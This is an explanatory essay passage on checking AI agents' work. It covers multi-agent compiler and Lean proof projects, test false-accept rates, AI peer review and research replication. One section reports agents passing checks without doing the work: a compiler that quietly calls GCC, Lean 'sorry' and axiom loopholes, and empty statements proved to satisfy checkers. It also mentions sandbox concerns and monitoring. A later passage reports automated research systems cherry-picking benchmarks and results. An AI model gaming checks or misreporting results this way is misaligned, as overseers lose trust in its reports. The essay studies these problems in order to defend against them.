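As long as there were hundreds of separate failing tests, each agent could work on a different one. But the Linux kernel was effectively one giant test, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. A script compiled most of the kernel with GCC and a random selection of files with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the script compiled some of the selected files with GCC as well, to narrow down the cause. If one file in 1,000 is at fault, halving the number of possible files each time finds it in about ten builds. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler compiled both files in a particular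 pair, and finding those pairs took a further search.

### Repairs that break something else

Toward the end of the project, new features and bug fixes often broke things that had worked before. Errors of this kind accumulate faster than the product rule predicts, because every new piece of work can damage every earlier one. If each new piece has a probability b of breaking any given earlier piece, independently of the others, then after n pieces

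P(nothing broken) = (1 − b)^(n(n−1)/2)

With b = 0.1%, a project of 20 pieces has an 83% chance of ending with nothing broken, and a project of 100 pieces has a 0.7% chance. For 100 pieces, the ordinary product rule with a 0.1% error rate per step would give 90%.

A check that covers only the newest piece cannot detect this damage, so the system has to rerun the old tests after each change. Carlini added an automatic pipeline that did this and enforced stricter rules for new changes, but breakage still limited what the agents could add.

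Rerunning every test also takes time, so the test program had a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests, with a different sample for each agent. A fault that makes just one test fail has a 10% chance of showing up in one agent's 10% sample, but an 81% chance of showing up in at least one of 16 such samples.

Prove2Me, a platform where agents write Lean proofs together, prevents most of this breakage. It stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof, and nobody can change a statement after publication. Other proofs depend only on the statement, so an agent can replace a proof without affecting anything built on it.

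Fixed theorem statements also make agents less dependent on each other's proofs. An agent can prove the tenth theorem while the ninth is still unproved, because it needs only the ninth theorem's statement. A failed attempt to prove the ninth does not affect the tenth. But if the ninth statement turns out to be false, work that relied on it may be wasted.

### Proofs with tens of thousands of steps

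According to Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked proof, which dozens of Claude agents had written in Lean the month before. That proof uses 29,511 theorems. If one bad proof were enough to spoil the result, unchecked workers would need an error rate of about one in 43,000 theorems to have an even chance of success.

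| Project | Agents | Time | Lean code | Human direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, first run | Dozens | 11 days | 13 million lines | Occasional comments on priorities |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, second run | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | About 1.9 million lines | None during the run |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Dozens | 24 days | 43.1 million lines | Staff directed the agents |

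Even with checking, several early attempts in the first run failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, which kept a graph of all the statements and their dependencies so that agents could see what to prove next.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) calls the second run a toy experiment. This run replaced Prove2Me with ordinary tools. The agents shared code through Git and used a database to claim tasks and leave notes. They used a third as many output tokens as the first run, but they started with 59 intermediate milestones and 47 lemmas that the first run had already proved. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the newer model or the larger team.

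The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. The company Axiom Math had agents translate it into Lean. Its paper *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports 34 noteworthy deviations from the published arguments, or about one for every 440 pages, besides many small slips. The theorem survived because people and agents could repair each fault. If errors like these had been impossible to repair, a proof of this length would have had practically no chance of being right.

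The most serious fault was in a 1986 proof of one component, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, a key claim in that proof fails for the group PSL₂(49). Axiom's team and two specialists in the field proved a new theorem to fill the gap.

A team led from Tsinghua University had earlier formalized four theorems that lead toward the same classification. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes a network of 30,298 statements whose longest chain of dependencies has 458 levels. The work took about seven months. The system stopped and referred doubtful cases to a person, which is slower than full automation but keeps a wrong reading of the literature from spreading through hundreds of levels.

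### True proofs of the wrong statement

A sound proof checker won't accept a proof of a false statement, so false statements in these projects mainly led to wasted work. During the first Fermat run, agents usually checked each other's statements before anyone tried to prove them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that this caught several false ones early. On the last day, one reviewing agent approved a false lemma after arguing that one case was fine. Another agent calculated that case and found a counterexample before anyone started a proof.

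A true statement that doesn't match the intended mathematics is more dangerous, because it can pass the proof checker. Chen and colleagues cite an audit of AI-written formalizations in which only about 43% of the proved statements were faithful to the intended mathematics. In the notation of the check-and-retry rule, q, the share of accepted work that is wrong, is therefore about 57%. This is not the false-accept rate, which also depends on how many unfaithful statements failed to get a proof.

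Retrying can even raise q if the same worker writes both the statement and the proof, because statements that are easy to prove are more likely to pass the checker, and empty statements are the easiest to prove. Suppose 10% of a worker's statements are empty and always provable, while the other 90% are faithful and the worker proves 30% of those. Empty statements will then make up 27% of the accepted work.

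Prove2Me deals with this by having people approve the final goal, the definitions it depends on and the main milestones before the proving starts. Agents can add any other lemmas. An unhelpful lemma can't corrupt the result, because the agents still have to prove the approved goal.

To help people who can't read Lean, a separate agent translates each formal statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the original. The person then compares the translation with the original. In one example, the agent pointed out that two sets in a statement didn't have to be complementary or related at all, although the statement's name contained the word "complement".

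How much people have to check depends on the theorem. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line, and a separate tool confirmed that the agents had proved exactly that statement. The classification of finite simple groups lists 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptions, and a mistake in any of their definitions could change the theorem's meaning.

Theorems can also pass every local check without forming a complete proof. Prove2Me compiled each Fermat proof using only the statements it relied on. If theorem A relied on B and B relied on A, both could pass without establishing anything. The team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, checked for circular dependencies, and built everything as a single project. It also ran a second version of Lean's kernel, written independently in another programming language, in case the first had a bug.

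### How much wrong work tests accept

Ordinary tests accept far more wrong work than a proof checker does. In the repeat of the Knight–Leveson experiment with coding agents, 200 acceptance tests rejected 21 faulty programs but accepted another 21 that later failed on at least one input, an estimated false-accept rate of 50%.

With a 5% step error rate and no false rejects, the check-and-retry formula predicts that 2.6% of accepted steps would be wrong. All twenty steps of the invoice feature would be right 59% of the time, compared with 36% without tests. Even with tests, a chain of 100 steps would succeed 7% of the time. For all twenty steps to be right 90% of the time, the tests would have to catch nine out of ten wrong results.

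This calculation counts a program as wrong even if it fails very rarely, and a rare fault may never affect the next worker. Rare faults are also the hardest to catch, since a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects a share f of inputs requires about 3/f random tests. Most of the failing programs shared a geometry mistake that affected about 419 inputs per million, so catching it would have taken roughly 7,000 tests, each with a known right answer, instead of 200.

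Even heavily tested software has undiscovered faults. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem on 123 open-source libraries, all from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzzing tests on open-source code (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Claude turned the fuzzing tests into formal statements and proved that the compiled test programs could not crash with a memory error on any input up to 64 megabytes (OpenNET, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026), a range that would be impossible to test input by input.

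During the project, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. But most of the new proofs, like the fuzzing tests, cover only crashes, so a library that misreads a file without crashing still passes. For zlib, a compression method, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version follows the published specification.

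Property-based tests can find some wrong answers that don't cause crashes, but finding a bug doesn't ensure that the repair addresses its cause. In an earlier Anthropic project, an agent used these tests on more than 100 Python packages and found a bug in a NumPy random-number function that already had tests. The agent's proposed repair was wrong, and the researchers traced the bug to an unstable calculation.

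### Passing the check without doing the work

An agent that works until a check passes may find a way to pass that its designers didn't intend. Part of Linux's startup on ordinary PCs requires 16-bit code that fits into 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler could produce 16-bit code, but the result took up more than 60 kilobytes, so the finished compiler calls GCC for this phase, which Carlini describes as cheating. The compiler would still pass a test that checks only whether Linux starts, although the goal was a compiler with no outside dependencies. He could have removed GCC from the test machine, but the tests used it as a reference.

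Proof checkers have similar loopholes. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, or declare the desired result as a new axiom. Prove2Me rejects submissions that do either, and it requires the proved statement to match the published one exactly. These rules work because there are few ways to cheat in Lean and a program can detect them. The ways to cheat a software test suite are harder to list, since code can recognize a test input, call another program or alter the tests themselves.

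As one defense, the invoice company could store its acceptance tests where no coding agent can edit them, and hide some so that a worker can't write code to fit them. But hidden tests give less useful feedback on a retry, because the worker learns only that something failed.

Checking the final result also doesn't show how an agent behaved while producing it. Lean would accept a correct proof even if the agent had broken out of its sandbox to write it. In the second Fermat run, each agent therefore worked without internet access, a classifier examined every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterward. Anyone who uses short tasks to confine AI systems needs these controls as well as the tests.

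### The price of checking and the price of building checks

Once a formal statement exists, checking its proof costs almost nothing compared with writing it. A full build of the first Fermat proof takes 5 hours 52 minutes on 96 processor cores, or about 70 seconds of one core per theorem. Writing the proof took about six billion output tokens, which would cost $240,000, or about $8 per theorem, at the list price of $40 per million in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The second run would cost about $80,000. These rough figures leave out input tokens, and the first run used an internal model with no list price. Still, checks are so cheap that there is no reason to write several theorems between them.

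Before AI agents wrote proofs, most formal verification was too expensive because it took so much human labor. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Formalizing the Feit–Thompson theorem, part of the classification of finite simple groups, took six years. The Tsinghua team's agents formalized that theorem and three others in about seven months.

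But in all of these projects, people had already done much of the work of deciding what counts as correct. The compiler project had existing test suites and GCC. The Fermat agents had Mathlib, a large library of formal mathematics, and a published proof to follow. The 123 libraries had fuzzing tests that Claude could turn into formal statements. The $20,000 for the compiler does not include Carlini's time or the years other people spent writing its test suites.

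The company with the invoice feature would have to build its own checks. If it gives each of the twenty steps to a worker and asks another worker to write the tests from the same requirements, it pays for roughly twice as many runs. Both workers might also misread the same sentence. A person can reduce that risk by checking a few orders by hand, including one with cents, one with a refund and one in a foreign currency.

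Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of expertise, but the Fermat and compiler projects support their point. They also describe how an engineer at Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize a software toolkit and received 16 sets of bug fixes. This was clearly useful, but a proof about a formal model of the code applies to the code itself only if the two match. The library project avoided that problem by working on the compiled instructions.

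Checks need upkeep too. When the Fermat team moved its proof to a newer version of Lean, 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files changed, and 5,672 of them needed individual repairs, even though the mathematics had not changed. A company that checks every step has to maintain the checks for as long as it maintains the product, and whenever the requirements change, it has to revise the tests before the workers can rely on them again.

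### Requirements that no test states

The compiler passes nearly all of its tests, but even with every optimization on, it generates slower code than GCC does with none. Carlini also considers the compiler's own source code reasonable but far below expert quality. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler framework, reviewed the compiler and called it a "competent textbook implementation", according to the programmer Willison. Speed would be easy to test, since a program can time another program, but it is much harder to write a test for whether the next developer will understand the code.

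The first Fermat proof has similar shortcomings. About two in five theorem statements in its files repeat one from another file word for word, and the published version has no comments. Several famous theorems appear only in the restricted form this proof needed. These shortcomings don't make the proof less certain, but they keep the files out of Mathlib, whose maintainers want general results that people can read and reuse. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a long-running project to formalize the same theorem, praised the achievement but said we learn nothing about mathematics from it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

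Shortcomings like these can turn into errors in a longer chain. If the third worker on the invoice feature writes a query that is correct but hard to understand, its tests pass and the chain continues. Months later, another worker misunderstands the query while adding a second currency and breaks it. The original tests can catch the mistake only if one of them covers a case that the new code gets wrong.

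## Checking research that has no mechanical test

Suppose the company with the invoice feature wants to know whether the new export makes customers more likely to renew. An AI worker could compare the renewal rates of customers who do and don't use the export, and write up an answer within an hour. No test suite or proof checker can confirm that answer, because nobody knows yet what it should be. The company could offer the export to a random half of its new customers and compare the two groups, but with annual subscriptions it would have to wait a year.

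The *generation-verification gap* is the difference between how hard it is to produce a piece of work and how hard it is to tell whether it is right. Puzzles and formal proofs are hard to produce and easy to check, while experimental findings are often harder to check than to produce. A choice of research direction is harder still to check, because even if a project succeeds, the company won't know what it would have learned from the projects it turned down.

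### Where checking is easier than finding

Computer scientists formalize this idea as the class of problems called NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a program can check quickly. For example, a completed sudoku grid is evidence that the puzzle has a solution. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) cites internet encryption, which depends on problems whose solutions take a split second to check but are practically impossible to find. If checking is that much easier than finding, even an unreliable AI can be useful.

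Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) write in *The Future of Facts* that, for many problems, finding a solution is provably harder than checking one. For problems in NP, though, such a proof would settle the P versus NP question, which asks whether every solution that is quick to check is also quick to find.

A completed sudoku grid contains everything needed to check it, but a research paper rarely does. It may leave out analyses that the researchers tried and dropped, or faults in how they collected the data. Problems in NP are also guaranteed to have easily checked evidence only for "yes" answers, and showing that a large puzzle has no solution can be much harder. Many research claims similarly require showing that something doesn't exist. The claim that the export causes renewals, for example, implies that nothing else about the customers explains the pattern, and a reviewer has no complete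 list of other explanations to rule out.

Jason Wei's 2025 essay *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* informally describes how the gap between the effort of doing a task and the effort of checking it varies by degree. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. An answer found by searching a hundred websites may take a moment to confirm. But checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing a new hypothesis can take years.

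According to Wei's "verifier's law", the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The tasks best suited to this training have an objective answer and a quick, reliable check that can score many attempts at once. The export question has an objective answer, but testing it requires a year-long trial that gives a noisy result.

Wei points out that preparation can make a task easier to verify, as an answer key does for an exam. Before looking at any data, the company could decide which customers to count and how large a difference would matter. A program could then check whether the worker followed the plan, but not whether the plan was good.

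### How well models check answers

In early experiments, models were poor judges of their own work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review their answers and try again without outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of 200 school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two, so it must have changed at least 13 right answers to wrong ones.

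GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5% when the researchers used the correct answers to decide when it should stop revising an answer. Another attempt could sometimes improve the model's answer, but the model couldn't identify when one was needed. Debate between several copies of a model did not replace a good verifier either. With nine responses from GPT-3.5, debate reached 83.0% accuracy, while a simple vote reached 88.2%.

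Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined the gap in a way that researchers can measure. For a verifier that simply accepts or rejects, it is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. If ε is the worker's error rate and q is the share of accepted work that is wrong, then

gap = (1 − q) − (1 − ε) = ε − q

In the earlier chain of 100 steps with one check per step, ε was 5% and q was 0.55%, so the gap was about 4.4 percentage points. A gap of zero means checking doesn't help.

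For some small models, nearly every way of checking either did not improve accuracy or reduced it, although the models could solve some of the problems. Among larger models, checking achieved more of the possible improvement as training compute increased, provided that the models reasoned before giving a score. Checking helped more when the verifier was stronger and less when the worker was. The worker's effect is partly arithmetic, because a worker with a 1% error rate can improve by at most one percentage point. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained a model on the answers it had accepted, the gain from checking fell to about zero within a few rounds.

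A model that checks facts from memory could approve a claim based on a finding that researchers have since corrected. Davidson and colleagues taught invented facts to eight open models, which learned to recognize a fact before they could state it. After the researchers retrained them on new answers, the models gave those answers when asked but still accepted the old ones. A checker therefore needs to be given the current sources.

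### Errors planted in scientific papers

Researchers test AI reviewers by planting errors in published papers, because the papers have no list of existing errors to check a review against. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) put 357 errors into 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers. The errors ranged from a slightly misquoted value to a conclusion that contradicted the cited source. A panel of three models from different companies judged whether each review had found the planted errors.

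The table shows the share of planted errors that three of the twelve reviewers found in the astrophysics papers. All three worked from detailed instructions. Claude Code could also run programs, and Skepthical, which the researchers built, had separate agents for each kind of error.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
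| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% |
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |

Claude Code did best on numbers because it wrote small programs to check them. Skepthical did best on citations because it had to retrieve the cited papers and compare them with the claims. On the machine-learning papers, where the models seemed to know the literature better, GPT-5.5 found 81% of all errors and Skepthical 77%, a difference that could be due to chance. Skepthical combines models from three companies, so we can't tell how much of its lead in astrophysics comes from its tools.

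The choice of model made the largest difference. Given only a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Two small models trained specifically on peer reviews found less than 3% of the errors in either field.

Even the best astrophysics reviewer missed about 29% of single errors. Most systems wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of the unaltered papers. Suppose a research project has twenty steps, each with a 5% chance of error, and a reviewer misses 29% of the wrong steps and rejects 10% of the right ones. About 1.7% of accepted steps would then be wrong, and the whole project would be correct 71% of the time, compared with 36% without review.

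In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. Two reviewers that each missed 29% of the errors, as the best system did, would together miss about 8% if their misses were independent. The whole group missed 7%, which is only slightly better. Litvak did not measure false positives, which also add up when a company pools several reviewers' output.

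In all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Missing content was also the kind of fault most likely to go unnoticed in messages between agents. A checklist of what each paper must report could help, because the reviewer would then look for the missing item.

These studies probably make review look easier than it is. Both used objective errors planted in specific places, and a checker may miss a larger share of the mistakes a worker makes naturally. Neither study tested whether reviewers could tell an important question from a trivial one.

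### Errors in code, analysis and interpretation

The export study could go wrong in its code or in its analysis. The code might count a customer with two accounts twice, which a test on a few known customers would catch. The analysis might compare everyone who ever used the export with everyone who never did. Customers who stay longer have more chances to use it, so the comparison would favor the export even if it had no effect, and rerunning the code would give the same misleading number.

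Even a sound analysis can be misinterpreted. For example, well-organized businesses may be more likely both to export their invoices and to renew their subscriptions. It would then be wrong to conclude that the export causes renewals, even if the numbers were right.

An audit of Kosmos, an AI system for data-driven research, found the highest error rate in interpretation. In a run of up to 12 hours, the system's agents write an average of 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to check them without seeing the supporting code or citations. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

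| Type of statement | Supported | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The synthesis figure is based on 19 statements, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 36% and 77%. The developers also chose the three reports, which they describe as representative. Some of the wrong syntheses may repeat an error from an analysis or a paper, and the audit doesn't separate those from new errors of reasoning.

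In one run from the same paper, Kosmos analyzed the data well but drew too strong a conclusion. It studied chemical measurements from the brains of cooled mice and closely matched human researchers' numbers. It then ruled out one explanation, that the brain was making certain molecules from scratch. But the data recorded how much of each molecule was present at a single moment, not how fast the brain was making it, so they couldn't settle the question.

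Other errors are invisible in the finished paper. According to *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026), a 2025 evaluation of two automated research systems found four kinds of failure:

- choosing favorable benchmarks
- letting test data leak into the training data
- misusing metrics
- selecting results after seeing them

The evaluators needed the systems' logs and code to detect these failures. If a worker runs twenty analyses and reports the best one, a reviewer who sees only the report cannot tell that it ran the other nineteen.

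AI reviewers seem particularly useful for comparing a paper with its code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. One paper described 1,000 random repetitions of a test, but an AI reviewer found that the code ran only 68 fixed ones, one for each brain region. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) gives auditors the record of the research so they can look for claims of validation steps that never happened.

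Scientific code is also harder to test than an invoice export, because the expected results may be wrong. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) used SciCode, a set of research problems with numerical tests written by scientists. An independent audit of those problems found contradictory instructions, answers nobody could reproduce, and tests so strict they rejected correct solutions. Some code counted as defective in the study may therefore have been correct.

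### The human baseline

Human reviewers often disagree with each other. In 2014 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS gave 166 submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. If the committees had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on more than a third. Each committee rejected roughly half of the papers the other accepted. A repeat with 882 submissions in 2021 gave similar results. The committees were mostly judging merit, though, and reviewers who agree that a paper is correct can still disagree about whether it is interesting.

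Human reviewers also miss most planted errors. In a British medical journal's trial of its own reviewers, published in 2008, reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors (29%) planted in the first paper they received. The errors and fields differ from those in the AI studies, so the rates are not directly comparable. Still, a company that replaced AI review with one human reader would have no reason to expect a low false-accept rate.

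Replication, which means repeating a study with new data, is a stronger check. In 2015 a large group of researchers reported that when they repeated 100 psychology studies, 36% of the replications found a statistically significant effect, compared with 97% of the originals. Replication also has a false-reject rate, because a new study can fail to reproduce a correct finding if it is too small or differs in some important detail.

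Replication is also expensive. A project to replicate important cancer studies planned 193 experiments and completed 50. It took eight years and cost about $2 million, or $40,000 per completed experiment. Suppose a check cost that much, and AI workers did each research step for $10 with a 5% error rate. The exact formula for the check interval then gives one replication about every 19 steps, at an average cost of about $5,600 per step.

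The reviewer from the earlier example, who leaves 1.7% of steps wrong, would lengthen the interval to about 59 steps and cut the cost to about $1,900 per step, before counting the reviews. Replication would still account for nearly all of the total, so making the workers cheaper would hardly change it.

AI agents might make some replications cheaper, at least in fields where an experiment is a computer program. In OpenAI's PaperBench, released in 2025, agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code. OpenAI worked with the papers' authors to break the papers down into 8,316 requirements. The best agent in the first tests scored 21%, and agents were much better at writing the code than at reproducing the results.

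Grading these attempts took experts tens of hours per paper, so OpenAI used a model as the judge and tested it against human grades. The requirements measure agreement with the original paper, so an agent that faithfully repeats a badly designed experiment gets full marks.

### When a flaw appears months later

Replication can take so long that a team has to decide whether to continue before the result arrives. Suppose that each step of a research project takes time t and is wrong with probability ε, and that a flaw always becomes visible after a further delay D. The team continues in the meantime. When a flaw appears, it returns to the faulty step and repeats everything since. On average there are ε/(1 − ε) failed attempts for each successful one, and each failure wastes t + D, so the average time per correct step is

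(t + εD) / (1 − ε)

The table uses an error rate of 10% and a delay of 26 weeks. The last row adds an instant review that catches 70% of errors and never rejects correct work.

| Policy | Weeks per correct step if a step takes one week | Weeks per correct step if a step takes almost no time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait for each result before continuing | 30 | 29 |
| Continue and roll back when a flaw appears | 4.0 | 2.9 |
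| Continue, with an instant review of each step | 2.0 | 0.9 |

Continuing is much faster than waiting, even though some work is wasted. If AI cut the time for each step from a week to almost nothing, the average time per correct step would fall only from 4.0 weeks to 2.9, because the project would spend nearly all its time following wrong results. An immediate but imperfect review saves more time than that, even if each step still takes a week.

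This calculation assumes that the flaw always appears and that the team can trace it to the right step. But a failed experiment may cast doubt on a series of earlier results. The team also needs the data, code and reasoning from the step it returns to, which might be months old and produced by a worker that no longer exists.

Rollback also can't reverse decisions that others have based on the finding, such as a price change by the sales team. The company can limit the damage by labeling the finding as provisional and keeping a list of the decisions that depend on it.

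### How much research divides into checkable parts

A program can easily check much of the work in a research project, such as whether code runs, whether a table matches the data and whether a quotation appears in its source. Machine-learning research is especially suited to such checks because many experiments end in a score that researchers can compare with the previous one.

Progress at Anthropic is some evidence that this is enough to speed up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building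 AI*, METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

That evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, so it shows that AI can help researchers build models that do better on such tasks. It says less about research where the result itself is hard to judge. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how METR assessed the difficulty of checking results. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.)

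Research can also tolerate mistakes that would ruin a chain. A company that explores ten separate ideas may need only one to work. If each independently has a 20% chance of working, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. A bad choice of direction then wastes only the work spent on it.

The company still has to recognize which ideas worked. Suppose its reviewer accepts 29% of the failed ideas and 90% of the successful ones. Of ten ideas, it will on average accept 2.3 failures and 1.8 successes, so more than half of the accepted ideas will be failures. Generating more ideas of the same quality doesn't improve that proportion. Testing every accepted idea would identify the failures, but in the export example each trial takes a year.

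Models have also lagged at judging ideas. In METR's latest capability tests, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing new AI evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. An expert has to read and score each design, so METR collects results more slowly than it does from tasks that a program can grade.
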